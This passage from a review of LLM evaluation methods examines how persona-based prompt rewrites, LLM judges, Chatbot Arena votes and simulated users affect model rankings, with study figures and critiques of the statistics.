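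In the last step, two models answer the prompt and the benchmark's own tests check their code. If only one answer passes, it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges are told which persona they are judging for and pick a winner or a tie on each of the seven qualities. The verdict combines these results using the persona's weights. The judges see each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The four model pairs were GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B (a small open model from OpenAI), GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B. Most people would expect the first model in each pair to be better.

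### The reversals

For the Beginner, rewriting the prompts reversed the result between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate for two of the personas.

| Prompt | Beginner | Advanced Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 93% |
| One to three words added for the persona | 16% | 84% |
| Full rewrite | 77% | 58% |

All the personas share the original prompt, so the gap between 3% and 91% in the top row comes from the description that the judges read. The judges were told they were choosing for a beginner, but GPT-5.1 was given only the problem. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 often gives short, solution-focused answers, while GPT-OSS-20B writes long, tutor-like ones, which judges prefer when choosing for a beginner. When the prompt asks for explanations, GPT-5.1 includes them and the judges prefer its answers.

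This reading is plausible. Correctness has little to do with the result, since both models passed the tests in roughly 94% of cases on the original prompts and the judges were mostly choosing between two working solutions. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the shift either. Changing "a function" to "a simple function" moved the Beginner figure from 3% to 16%, even though the changed prompt is usually shorter than the neutral paraphrases.

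For the Beginner, win rates in the other pairs changed by very different amounts. GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o rose from about 9% to over 90%, an even larger change. Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against Gemma rose from 48% on the original prompts to 93% on the rewritten ones. Qwen3-32B's stayed at 54% against the smaller Qwen model.

The result depends heavily on how much a real beginner would spell out in a prompt. The people in *PRISM-X* wrote in fragments, and few students would ask for a recap and a closing reflection. If a student just asks for a simple function, the 16% row of the table applies, and GPT-OSS-20B still wins easily. The researchers built one profile from a beginner's public Reddit posts, and GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68% on 25 problems. But a model again wrote the prompts to imitate that person.

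GPT-5.1 also wrote the rewritten prompts in this comparison, besides being one of the two competitors and one of the three judges. The researchers checked for favouritism by removing both competitors from the panel, which left Qwen3-14B as the only judge. The Beginner result still reversed, going from 7% to 72%. But for the Advanced Developer, GPT-5.1 fell from 88% to 40%, losing the lead it had kept with the full panel.

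In another check, Qwen3-32B did the rewriting and GPT-5.1 didn't judge. The Beginner figure then rose only from 4% to 40%, and GPT-OSS-20B stayed ahead. The researchers suggest that the missing GPT-5.1 votes are a likely reason, but they can't be the whole reason. The three judges averaged 77% on GPT-5.1's rewrites, so even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other two must have averaged at least 65%. This suggests that the rewriting caused the rest of the drop to 40%. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B wrote different requests from the same description of a beginner, and that was enough to change the winner.

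### What six people made of the answers

Six graduate students each made 12 comparisons between answers, using the same format as the judges. The sample had 32 different comparisons, 24 from original prompts and 8 from personalised ones. It covered the Beginner and Advanced personas and two pairs of models, GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma.

On original prompts, the students' overall preferences matched the judges' 89% of the time and one another's 94% of the time. On personalised prompts, these figures fell to 50% and 40%. The judges agreed with one another on all the personalised items, but this is partly because the researchers had filtered out comparisons on which the judges didn't broadly agree.

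The verdicts on the seven separate qualities give more data. The table pools them.

| Who is compared | Agreement, original prompts | Agreement, personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| A person and an LLM judge | 58.6% | 35.3% |
| Two people | 54.5% | 27.6% |

There were three possible answers (A, B or a tie), so random guessing would match about a third of the time. Across all the personalised comparisons, agreement was 34.9% and Cohen's kappa was 0.03. People and judges were about equally consistent on the original prompts, but on the personalised prompts the judges agreed more often and people's agreement fell to chance. The gap was largest on clarity, one of the two qualities that matter most to the Beginner, where judges agreed with one another 83% of the time and people agreed with judges 26% of the time.

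One explanation is that the task was too hard. The students called it exhausting, and several admitted to skimming long answers. They also had to imagine someone else's needs, such as whether an analysis of the code's efficiency would satisfy an advanced developer. If they were close to guessing, their disagreement with the judges is not evidence for or against the judges.

The other explanation is that the judges share a preference that people don't. They might reward an answer for supplying every section the prompt listed, even if a reader wouldn't want them all. That would also explain why the judges agreed with one another. The people disagreed too much among themselves to provide a standard for testing this, and eight items would be too few anyway. The researchers call the personalised results inconclusive. They say the difficulty of the task can't rule out judge bias, and concede that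 the shifts "may partly reflect systematic judge preferences".

So the human study supports only half of the reversal. People agreed with the judges about which answers to a bare prompt suit a given persona, but the evidence that the stronger model wins once the prompt is rewritten comes only from the judges. The human study did not compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, the pair that went from 3% to 77%, and none of the students judged answers to their own problems.

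### Changing the voice without changing the request

A persona rewrite can change how a person sounds, what they ask for, or both. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tried to change only how the person sounds. They took 100 base personas and made 12 variants of each by adding one detail about age, education, native language or gender and sexual identity. A language model then rewrote every benchmark item in the voice of each of the 1,200 variants, with instructions to neither add nor lose information. A further check removed rewrites that no longer led to the right answer.

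They tested ten open-weight models on reading comprehension, commonsense questions and data-science coding. These tasks have right answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. The baseline was the same items rewritten in Standard American English, which separates the effect of the voice from any damage caused by rewriting itself.

Model scores varied with the persona used to rewrite the prompts. For Qwen-3-32B, accuracy fell from 0.78 with the best quarter of personas to 0.73 with the worst on the commonsense questions, and from 0.18 to 0.12 on coding. Across models, the paper reports average gaps of 11 and 28 percentage points on these two tasks, though these may be relative changes, judging by the Qwen figures. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter on all three tasks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of them were described as "less than high school-educated" and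 four as "elderly". Truong and colleagues stress that the rewrites show a model's assumptions about such people, and that only human participants could show how these people write.

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed. Truong and colleagues attribute this to choosing models of widely different ability, and warn that models of similar ability could easily swap places. In their simulation on a public coding leaderboard, a model could drop 19 places or climb 14 depending on the mix of personas. But the simulation changed one model's score and kept the others fixed, which is unlikely to happen given their own results. A persona that lowered one model's score tended to lower the others' too, with a correlation of 0.84 on reading comprehension and 0.44 on coding, although only 0.07 on the commonsense questions. When scores fall together, the order stays the same, so the simulation probably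 exaggerates how much personas would change the ranking.

This fits with the neutral paraphrases in *From Feelings to Metrics*, which also left the order mostly unchanged. The large reversals came from rewrites that added new demands. Personas may therefore change a ranking almost entirely through what they ask for rather than how they sound, but the two studies also scored answers differently. A judge choosing the answer that suits someone may be influenced by tone in ways that a coding test isn't. A developer can check whether the rewritten prompts ask for anything the originals didn't, which is much easier than recruiting a panel.

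### From invented scenarios to real conversations

A more demanding test than rewriting benchmark prompts is to rank models on synthetic inputs and then repeat the ranking on inputs from real people. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small scale for emotional support in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* Their main benchmark scored 49 models in conversations with a user simulated by GPT-5.5 about invented troubles such as grief or loneliness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the models from 1 to 10 on qualities such as holding back advice when a person mainly wants to be heard.

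The test used 30 conversations from ESConv, a collection of real exchanges in which one person supports another in distress. Five models wrote the supporter's side, while the distressed person's messages stayed exactly as written. Only three of the five models also had scores on the matching synthetic scenarios.

| Model | Synthetic scenarios | Replayed real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.06 | 8.29 |
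| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8.82 | 7.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.34 | 7.83 |

GPT-5.4 Pro dropped from second to third. Spearman's rho between the two orders was 0.50 and Kendall's tau was 0.33, which Huang and colleagues describe as partial transfer. A safer conclusion is that three models are too few to answer the question. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order would agree with the synthetic order at least this well half the time.

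All three models scored lower on the real conversations, and Huang and colleagues suggest that real people's messages are harder to respond to. Replaying the conversations may also have lowered the scores, as they partly acknowledge, because each message from the distressed person was a reply to what a human supporter had just written. If the model's question is about a sister and the next message is about a job, because the supporter had asked about that, the conversation stops making sense even if the model's reply was good.

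*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares ESConv with controlled synthetic counselling dialogues. Affirmation and suggestions from the supporter led to a drop in the other person's distress more often in ESConv than in the synthetic dialogues. What a good supporter says changes how the other person responds, and a replay with fixed messages removes that effect.

No person judged the replayed conversations either. The closest thing to a human check compared LLM judges' scores with people's ratings on about 65 of the original ESConv conversations. The correlation was 0.40, but Kendall's tau was only 0.15, and the raters were the supporters, who rated the relevance of their own replies. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of this kind are too unstable to use as a reference, so they rely on agreement among LLM judges from different companies. Such agreement is useful evidence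 of consistency, but the coding study showed that LLM judges can agree with one another on answers where people disagree with them and with each other.

### The same prompt in a real person's account

The same prompt may be a different input when a real user sends it, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can store facts about their users or draw on their history, and a benchmark run has none of this. To measure the difference, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 set prompts into their own logged-in accounts and copied the answers back. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, where each request starts without stored facts or history.

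Answers from real accounts were much more varied. When asked to recommend companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers without an account and 35% of answers from people's accounts. Patagonia went from 91% to 37%. On one medical multiple-choice question, the answers from real accounts covered all four options. The researchers had chosen benchmark questions on which the answers already varied, so answers to a typical exam question may vary less. The chat apps may also add their own instructions, so personal history isn't necessarily the only cause.

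Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real accounts in three ways. Two put other people's chat history before the question, and the answers varied less than those from real accounts. The third gave the model a written profile of a user, as a persona-based sweep does, and the answers tended to vary more than those from real accounts. The simulated users in *PRISM-X*, by contrast, wrote messages that were too alike. Personas can therefore make the questions too similar and the answers too varied, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

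It is less clear whether this changes a ranking. Wang and colleagues ran 514 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, with ten simulated users for each of two methods. A single model's score varied between users by about 3.7 points, which was the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalisation could completely reorder a ranking.

Variation between users could change the ranking if each model met a different user. If every model meets the same users and the developer averages the results, most of that variation should drop out of the comparison. The models could still differ in how much their scores fall, and there is one hint that they do. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one, while GPT-4o mini's score ranges with and without simulated users overlapped. The study is good evidence that inputs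 from real accounts are different, but it can't show that people would rank the models differently, because it tested only two models and didn't ask its 800 participants which answers they preferred.

### Agreement on a benchmark's own items

Developers often defend an automated ranking by having people judge a sample of its items. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this carefully for *PersistBench* and got an excellent result. Their benchmark tests how chatbots use stored facts about a user. A model fails if it brings up irrelevant facts, such as school memories in a medical answer, or bends an answer to fit the user's stored beliefs. An LLM judge scores each answer for these failures.

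For the human check, six annotators gave 150 ratings of answers from eight models, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these into scores. The correlation between the human scores and the automated failure rates was −0.896 for irrelevant facts and −0.884 for flattering beliefs. The sign is negative because better models fail less, so the two measures agree closely. On single answers, the judge and a human annotator agreed about 78% of the time on whether the answer failed, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.54.

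The models' failure rates varied widely, which made a high correlation easier to reach. On the irrelevant-fact items, GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the time and Grok-4 86%. *Whose Gold?* (2026) attributes the stability of its six-model leaderboards largely to the same cause. Pulipaka and colleagues are cautious about the size of the gaps in their human scores, since 150 ratings spread over eight models give about five per pair.

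The source of the items matters more for a sweep. A language model invented the stored facts and the questions. A search procedure then varied them repeatedly, favouring the combinations that most reliably made three target models fail, and human reviewers checked the resulting items for realism. The six annotators judged answers to these items, so their agreement shows that the judge recognises these failures much as people do. It does not show whether the same models would do worst on the facts and questions that real users bring, most of which were not selected to make models fail.

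Failure rates on the benchmark depend heavily on its items. In a control experiment on 50 items of each kind, Pulipaka and colleagues kept the questions, models and scoring method the same but replaced the stored facts with facts drawn at random from other items. Failure rates for flattering beliefs fell from 59–100% across models to 6–42%, and those for irrelevant facts fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. When the range shrinks this much, models that were far apart can end up close together, which makes them harder to rank.

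There is, however, some evidence of transfer. When the researchers placed 150 of the questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user, failure rates stayed close to the original ones, even if the earlier messages were about something else. But the final questions and stored facts still came from the benchmark. To test whether the ranking holds for real users, someone would have to run the eight models on memories and questions from people's actual accounts and have those people judge the answers.

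## Chatbot Arena votes judged again by language models

Chatbot Arena has collected millions of questions that people asked for their own reasons, each with the asker's vote on two answers. The studies of rewritten and invented prompts lacked such data. A researcher can show a language model the same question and answers and have it vote too. Because only the judge changes, this comparison isolates the judging step better than any other available test.

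### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the names after the visitor votes for the better answer. Votes cast after the names appear don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, which stops people from rewarding a favourite brand. The site draws two new models after each vote. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and an extension of it can adjust for an answer's style.

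Chatbot Arena began as a doctoral research project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. Its users are self-selected, so its ranking is one of several possible standards for human preference.

Arena scores use the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Small gaps therefore mean very little to a single user. A model that leads another by 10 points should win 51.4% of their battles, and one that leads by 40 should win 55.7%.

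### Benchmarks built to predict Arena

Developers can't wait for thousands of votes on every experimental version of a model, so from 2023 researchers built automatic leaderboards and tested how well they reproduced Arena's ranking. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions whose answers are judged by an LLM. Strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

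AlpacaEval used 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The judge strongly favored long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

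Arena-Hard took its prompts from Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo check each for seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 that scored well. Their headline correlation with Arena was 98.6%, but the figures were lower when they compared the three benchmarks on 20 of the top models of the time.

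| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau with Arena | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Pairs of models separated with confidence | 87% | 83% | 23% |

These high correlations are less informative than they look because the benchmarks' developers were trying to match Arena's rankings. Dubois and colleagues treated Arena as a "silver standard" to approximate. When developers try several prompt filters, judges and corrections and keep whatever brings their ranking closest to Arena's, some of the improvement is luck. Suppose ten designs are equally good, and each would average a correlation of 0.90 over many sets of 20 models. If their errors are independent, then on any one set the best of the ten will have a correlation of about 0.95. A fair test would use models released after the design was final.

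When a benchmark succeeds, model builders start optimizing for it, which also changes what it measures. Dubois and colleagues point out that answer length can predict human preferences well until this happens, after which long answers are no longer a sign of good ones. Even if the correlation holds for new models, it is evidence only about Arena's voters and mix of prompts.

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues applied the same filter to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to make a benchmark of 250 demanding prompts, and compared it with 250 prompts drawn at random. The judge's ranking of models correlated with Arena's at a rho of 0.92 on the demanding prompts and 0.46 on the random ones. Noise can't fully explain the difference, because the judge still separated 76% of the model pairs with confidence on the random prompts. It seems to have ranked the answers to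 ordinary requests by criteria that Arena's voters didn't share. More realistic prompts can therefore make an automated ranking less like the human one, at least when the judge is a language model. Arena has objected to treating results on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts and no human labels, as representative of Chatbot Arena.

### What a high correlation says about close rivals

MT-Bench had a rho of 0.90 even though it could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. This is possible because, as Balog and colleagues pointed out, a wide range of models raises a correlation. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a judge's score for each model is the human score plus an independent error, then

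correlation = S / √(S² + E²)

where S is the standard deviation of the models' human scores and E is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. Suppose E is 20 Arena points. For a set of models ranging from very weak to very strong, with S at 100, the correlation is 0.98. For a set of close rivals, with S at 15, it is 0.60. The judge is equally accurate in both cases.

For two models 10 points apart, this judge would pick the right one only about 64% of the time. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model needs to know this and can't learn it from the 0.98.

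This fits what Gao and colleagues found for similarly rated models. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 25 points when they kept only pairs within about 40 Arena points of each other. Persona-based sweeps often compare a handful of leading models, so they are more likely to involve these close comparisons than the easier ones behind the published correlations.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

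The benchmarks above use their own prompts, so their rankings can differ from Arena's because of the inputs as well as the judge. Han and Kim removed this problem by having LLM judges decide the same battles people had voted on. They took 4,000 battles from a public release of Arena data from 2025, covering 33 pairings of nine systems. They excluded ties, so each battle had one prompt, two answers and a vote for one of the answers.

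The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judged every battle twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If a judge's two verdicts differed, its result for that battle was a tie.

Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the main results. Their first hypothesis was the usual defence of LLM judges, that the judges can be wrong about many single comparisons and still rank the systems correctly. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 for single comparisons and a median tau above 0.8 for rankings.

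| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Correct among clear conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as expected, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. The nine systems form 36 pairs. The best two judges each ordered two pairs wrong, the middle two each ordered six wrong, and Luna ordered 15 wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing.

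The kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters, because a judge's tie can never match a vote for one answer and the judges called ties in 12–22% of battles. If people voted equally often for the left and right answers, the kappas and tie rates imply that, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%.

The nine systems were also hard to rank because all were leading models of their time, and people showed a clear preference in only 23 of the 33 pairs. Even a perfect judge might not have reached a tau of 1. But this can't explain why the results differed so much between judges, since all five saw the same battles. A developer who chose Haiku as the judge would have come close to the human ranking, but one who chose Luna would have learned almost nothing about it.

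A judge's price and general ability were no guide to how well it matched the voters, since Anthropic's cheapest model matched them better than its two larger ones. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim didn't test this. They ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge.

Han and Kim registered a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results. This makes the conclusion about the median slightly less reliable, although without Luna the median tau would be 0.78, still below the threshold. With so few judges, the range is more informative than the median.

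### Does it help if two judges agree?

A developer without human votes might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper models, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference. Clear conclusions from a single judge matched the human one 80% of the time on average, and conclusions that two judges shared matched it 90% of the time.

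The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone was right in 7 of 14 cases, and when another judge had to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right. But requiring agreement left no conclusion for 15 of the 23 pairs. Adding Luna as a check on Haiku would have reduced the number of correct conclusions from 22 to 7. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite changed nothing, because they were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the same one.

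Without human votes, the developer can't tell which of these situations they are in, because agreement between two good judges looks the same as agreement between a good judge and a bad one. A majority vote of all five judges didn't solve the problem either. Its tau was 0.78, lower than that of the best single judges.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, offer a better way to combine judges than counting heads. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each judge:

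P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γₖ × (A's score − B's score))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A judge with γ near zero gives almost random verdicts, so they barely affect the ranking. The method estimates the models' scores and the judges' γ values together, without human labels. In the paper's simulations, giving all judges equal weight produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as the data grew.

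This would probably have reduced Luna's influence. But γ measures how sharply a judge's verdicts follow the ranking that the panel's combined data support, and Xu and colleagues state that it doesn't measure correctness. If most of the panel shares a preference that people don't, the method will give the most weight to the judges in which that preference is strongest.

### Random errors or different tastes?

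More verdicts can make up for a judge's random disagreements with voters, but not for a consistent difference in taste. Han and Kim therefore simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but with random disagreements. For all five judges, the real tau fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulated results.

Tau for nine systems is too coarse to show whether the judges' errors were random. The problem is worst for Luna, which agrees with voters 54% of the time. If voters prefer one system 60% of the time and Luna's errors are random, Luna will prefer that system about 51% of the time. With roughly 120 battles per pair, that is indistinguishable from a tie, so random errors could have produced almost any order, and a good fit to the random-error model is weak evidence for it.

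Haiku and Flash-Lite exaggerated human voters' preference for Google's systems over Anthropic's. Han and Kim compared each system's share of wins under a judge with its share under voters, counting ties as half a win. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last and Google's two first and fourth. Random errors pull every share toward 50%, so a judge that makes them should score Anthropic's systems higher than voters did and Google's lower. Haiku and Flash-Lite instead scored Anthropic's systems 10 and 11 points lower than voters did and Google's 13 and 16 points higher.

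Opus and Sonnet scored the system from Alibaba 19 and 17 points lower than voters did. That system was in the middle of the human ranking, where random errors would hardly have changed its score. Both judges also favoured Anthropic's systems and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters placed it seventh. So the errors were at least partly systematic, which the taus alone couldn't show.

The exaggeration reduces the number of verdicts needed when a judge and the human voters prefer the same model. In 22 of the 23 clear pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the human preference reliably. Eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes, because voters disagree with one another. In 16 pairs, no sample of up to 100 verdicts from Luna was enough. A small set of human votes that shows which judge to use would therefore be more useful than thousands of extra verdicts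 from the wrong judge.

### Why one vote per battle isn't enough

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner in 2,351 of the battles, and in 15.8% of those all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in 3.5%. The same pattern can appear when the judges share no bias, so it does not establish that they share one.

Suppose 70% of readers would prefer answer A to answer B, and three excellent judges all pick A. If one reader votes, there is a 30% chance that the vote is for B and all three judges appear to be wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose readers are evenly split and the judges all pick A because it is longer. All three will then appear to be wrong half the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were independent. Only the second case involves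 a shared bias, but in both cases the data show one vote for B and three judges who picked A.

Han and Kim found some signs that voter noise is a large part of the explanation. When they averaged over all the battles between two systems, which cancels out much of the noise, the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 clear pairs. All three judges also contradicted the voter less often when the human preference between the two systems was stronger.

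Arena published its own study of AI judges in September 2026, in which models preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 battles. Han and Kim report that even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The 60.6% figure is ambiguous for the same reason.

Collecting several votes on each pair of answers would help show whether the original voter was in the minority or the LLM judges misjudged what most people prefer. But the new voters didn't ask the question, so they may prefer the answer that looks better to an outsider, as an LLM judge does, while the original voter knew what they needed. For prompts that depend on private context, the original vote could be the best evidence available.

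### How design choices move the result

Gao and colleagues varied all four parts of the automatic ranking procedure on 18 systems and compared the results with Arena's ranking. They found that the type of verdict can matter as much as the choice of judge. With AlpacaEval's prompts and Llama 3.1 70B as judge, ranking systems by their median score gave a rho of 0.18 with Arena's ranking, while having the same judge choose between two answers gave 0.90.

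Weaker judges tend to give nearly every answer the same score, so the median score hardly distinguishes the systems, but the small differences are still useful. When Gao and colleagues counted the higher of two scores on the same prompt as a win, rho rose from 0.18 to 0.88 with no new verdicts. Asking judges to pick the better answer usually worked better than asking them to grade how much better it was on a five-point scale. For a fixed number of verdicts, Gao and colleagues recommend using more prompts rather than more comparisons per prompt.

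Arena-Hard's prompts usually gave higher correlations than AlpacaEval's, although turning Llama's scores into wins gave a rho of only 0.72 on Arena-Hard. Its prompts may usually do better because they are difficult, but they also came from Arena's users, which helps predict Arena's results.

To save money, many benchmarks compare every model with one reference model instead of comparing every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut with five judges and 22 models, using each model in turn as the reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau between the resulting ranking and Arena's ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the reference. The worst choice was o3, the strongest model in the set.

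A very strong reference model beats nearly every other model, and when two models both lose to it, the result doesn't show which of them is better. On about 500 of the benchmark's 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. Only 45% of the comparisons with o3 helped to distinguish a pair of models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, which was closer to the middle of the ranking. To detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, a developer needs about 617 informative prompts. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the reference or about 1,010 with o3 Mini, and both are more than the benchmark has.

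A good reference model can closely reproduce the judge's full ranking and still leave it far from the human one. With Gemma 3 27B as the reference, the ranking had a tau of 0.96 with the one DeepSeek-V3 gave after comparing all the pairs, but only 0.51 with Arena's. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since the benchmark's 750 demanding requests aren't a random sample of what Arena's users ask. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mid-ranked model as the reference for large leaderboards and comparing all the pairs when there are only two or three models.

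The choice of statistic can also make a judge look better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies, including leading models of early 2026. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. With three verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figures follow the original MT-Bench paper in leaving out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the judges' trouble recognising when people see no difference. Leaving out ties hides this weakness, which matters most for close rivals because people are more likely to call their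 answers a tie.

In the same audit, Norman and colleagues warn against choosing a judge by its results on a different kind of task. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. They also found almost no relation between an answer's length and any judge's verdict, so the bias toward longer answers that AlpacaEval's correction targeted may have largely disappeared, at least with the instructions they gave the judges.

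### A judge trained on the votes

The most successful attempt to predict Arena uses Arena's own votes as training data. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. The judge is a reward model, trained to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from recent battles and compares its answers with other models' answers to the same prompts. The usual ranking method then combines these automatic votes with the human votes on the other models.

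Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the eventual human scores. Because these models were new, tuning the judge to their results can't explain the correlation, though such tuning could partly explain the older benchmarks' figures.

Arena also reported that, across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and always when they differed by more than 15. A 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52.2%, so AutoEval separates close models far better than the hypothetical judge with a correlation of 0.98 and an error of 20 points.

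The reward model was also 8–10% more accurate at predicting individual votes than general-purpose judges such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. But it was trained on millions of votes from the same population whose votes it predicted, and it judged answers to that population's own prompts. A persona-based sweep usually has neither advantage. Arena still has to keep adding recent votes to the training data, because users' preferences change and the differences between new models become harder to detect.

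## Simulated and real users in tutoring, writing and customer service

A language model can judge Chatbot Arena's battles because the answers already exist. Developers can't test a new tutor or customer-service agent that way, because what a student or customer types next depends on the agent's last reply. They usually use a simulated user instead, much as tests of medical chatbots use simulated patients. If the simulated user is more patient or better informed than a real one, the agent may succeed where it would have failed with a real user.

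### Tutoring and document writing

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine language models, 450 about mathematics and 459 about writing an email, a blog post or a creative piece. The workers had some control over their inputs, since they chose a maths problem from a bank of 1,000 or a writing topic that could be their own. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and after each one the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

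GPT-4o then took the person's place and held the conversations again, and a separate run of GPT-4o rated the assistant on the same scale.

GPT-4o, which also played the simulated users in *PRISM-X*, was unconvincing as a simulated student when it had no further guidance. Its messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people, and it was too polite. It also explained its reasoning in full, which left the tutor little to find out.

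To fix this, Dou and colleagues gave each simulated user a profile, which GPT-4o compiled from the real person's conversation. A profile had up to three parts:

- **Knowledge.** For a maths problem, this listed the concepts involved and how well the student knew each one. For a document, it listed preferences such as tone or how to sign off an email.
- **Writing style.** This covered spelling, grammar, sentence fragments and the use of mathematical notation.
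- **Interaction style.** This covered how often the person asked for clarification, how fully they answered questions and how they responded to corrections.

The two style parts had 29 entries for tutoring and 28 for documents. The simulator could also receive a target range for its message length.

In tutoring, interaction style helped most. On its own, it raised Spearman's rho between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. The full profile raised it only to 0.65, possibly because GPT-4o followed fewer of the interaction traits when it had more instructions. In document writing, the full profile raised rho from 0.55 to 0.70, but a length range with no profile did just as well, at 0.71. Writing style alone made little difference in either task. Dou and colleagues compared about ten set-ups on the same data, so some of the gain from the best ones may be luck.

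### What the 0.7 is a correlation over

Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, and their main correlation of about 0.7 is across those groups. They also report rho across single conversations and across models.

| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
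| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
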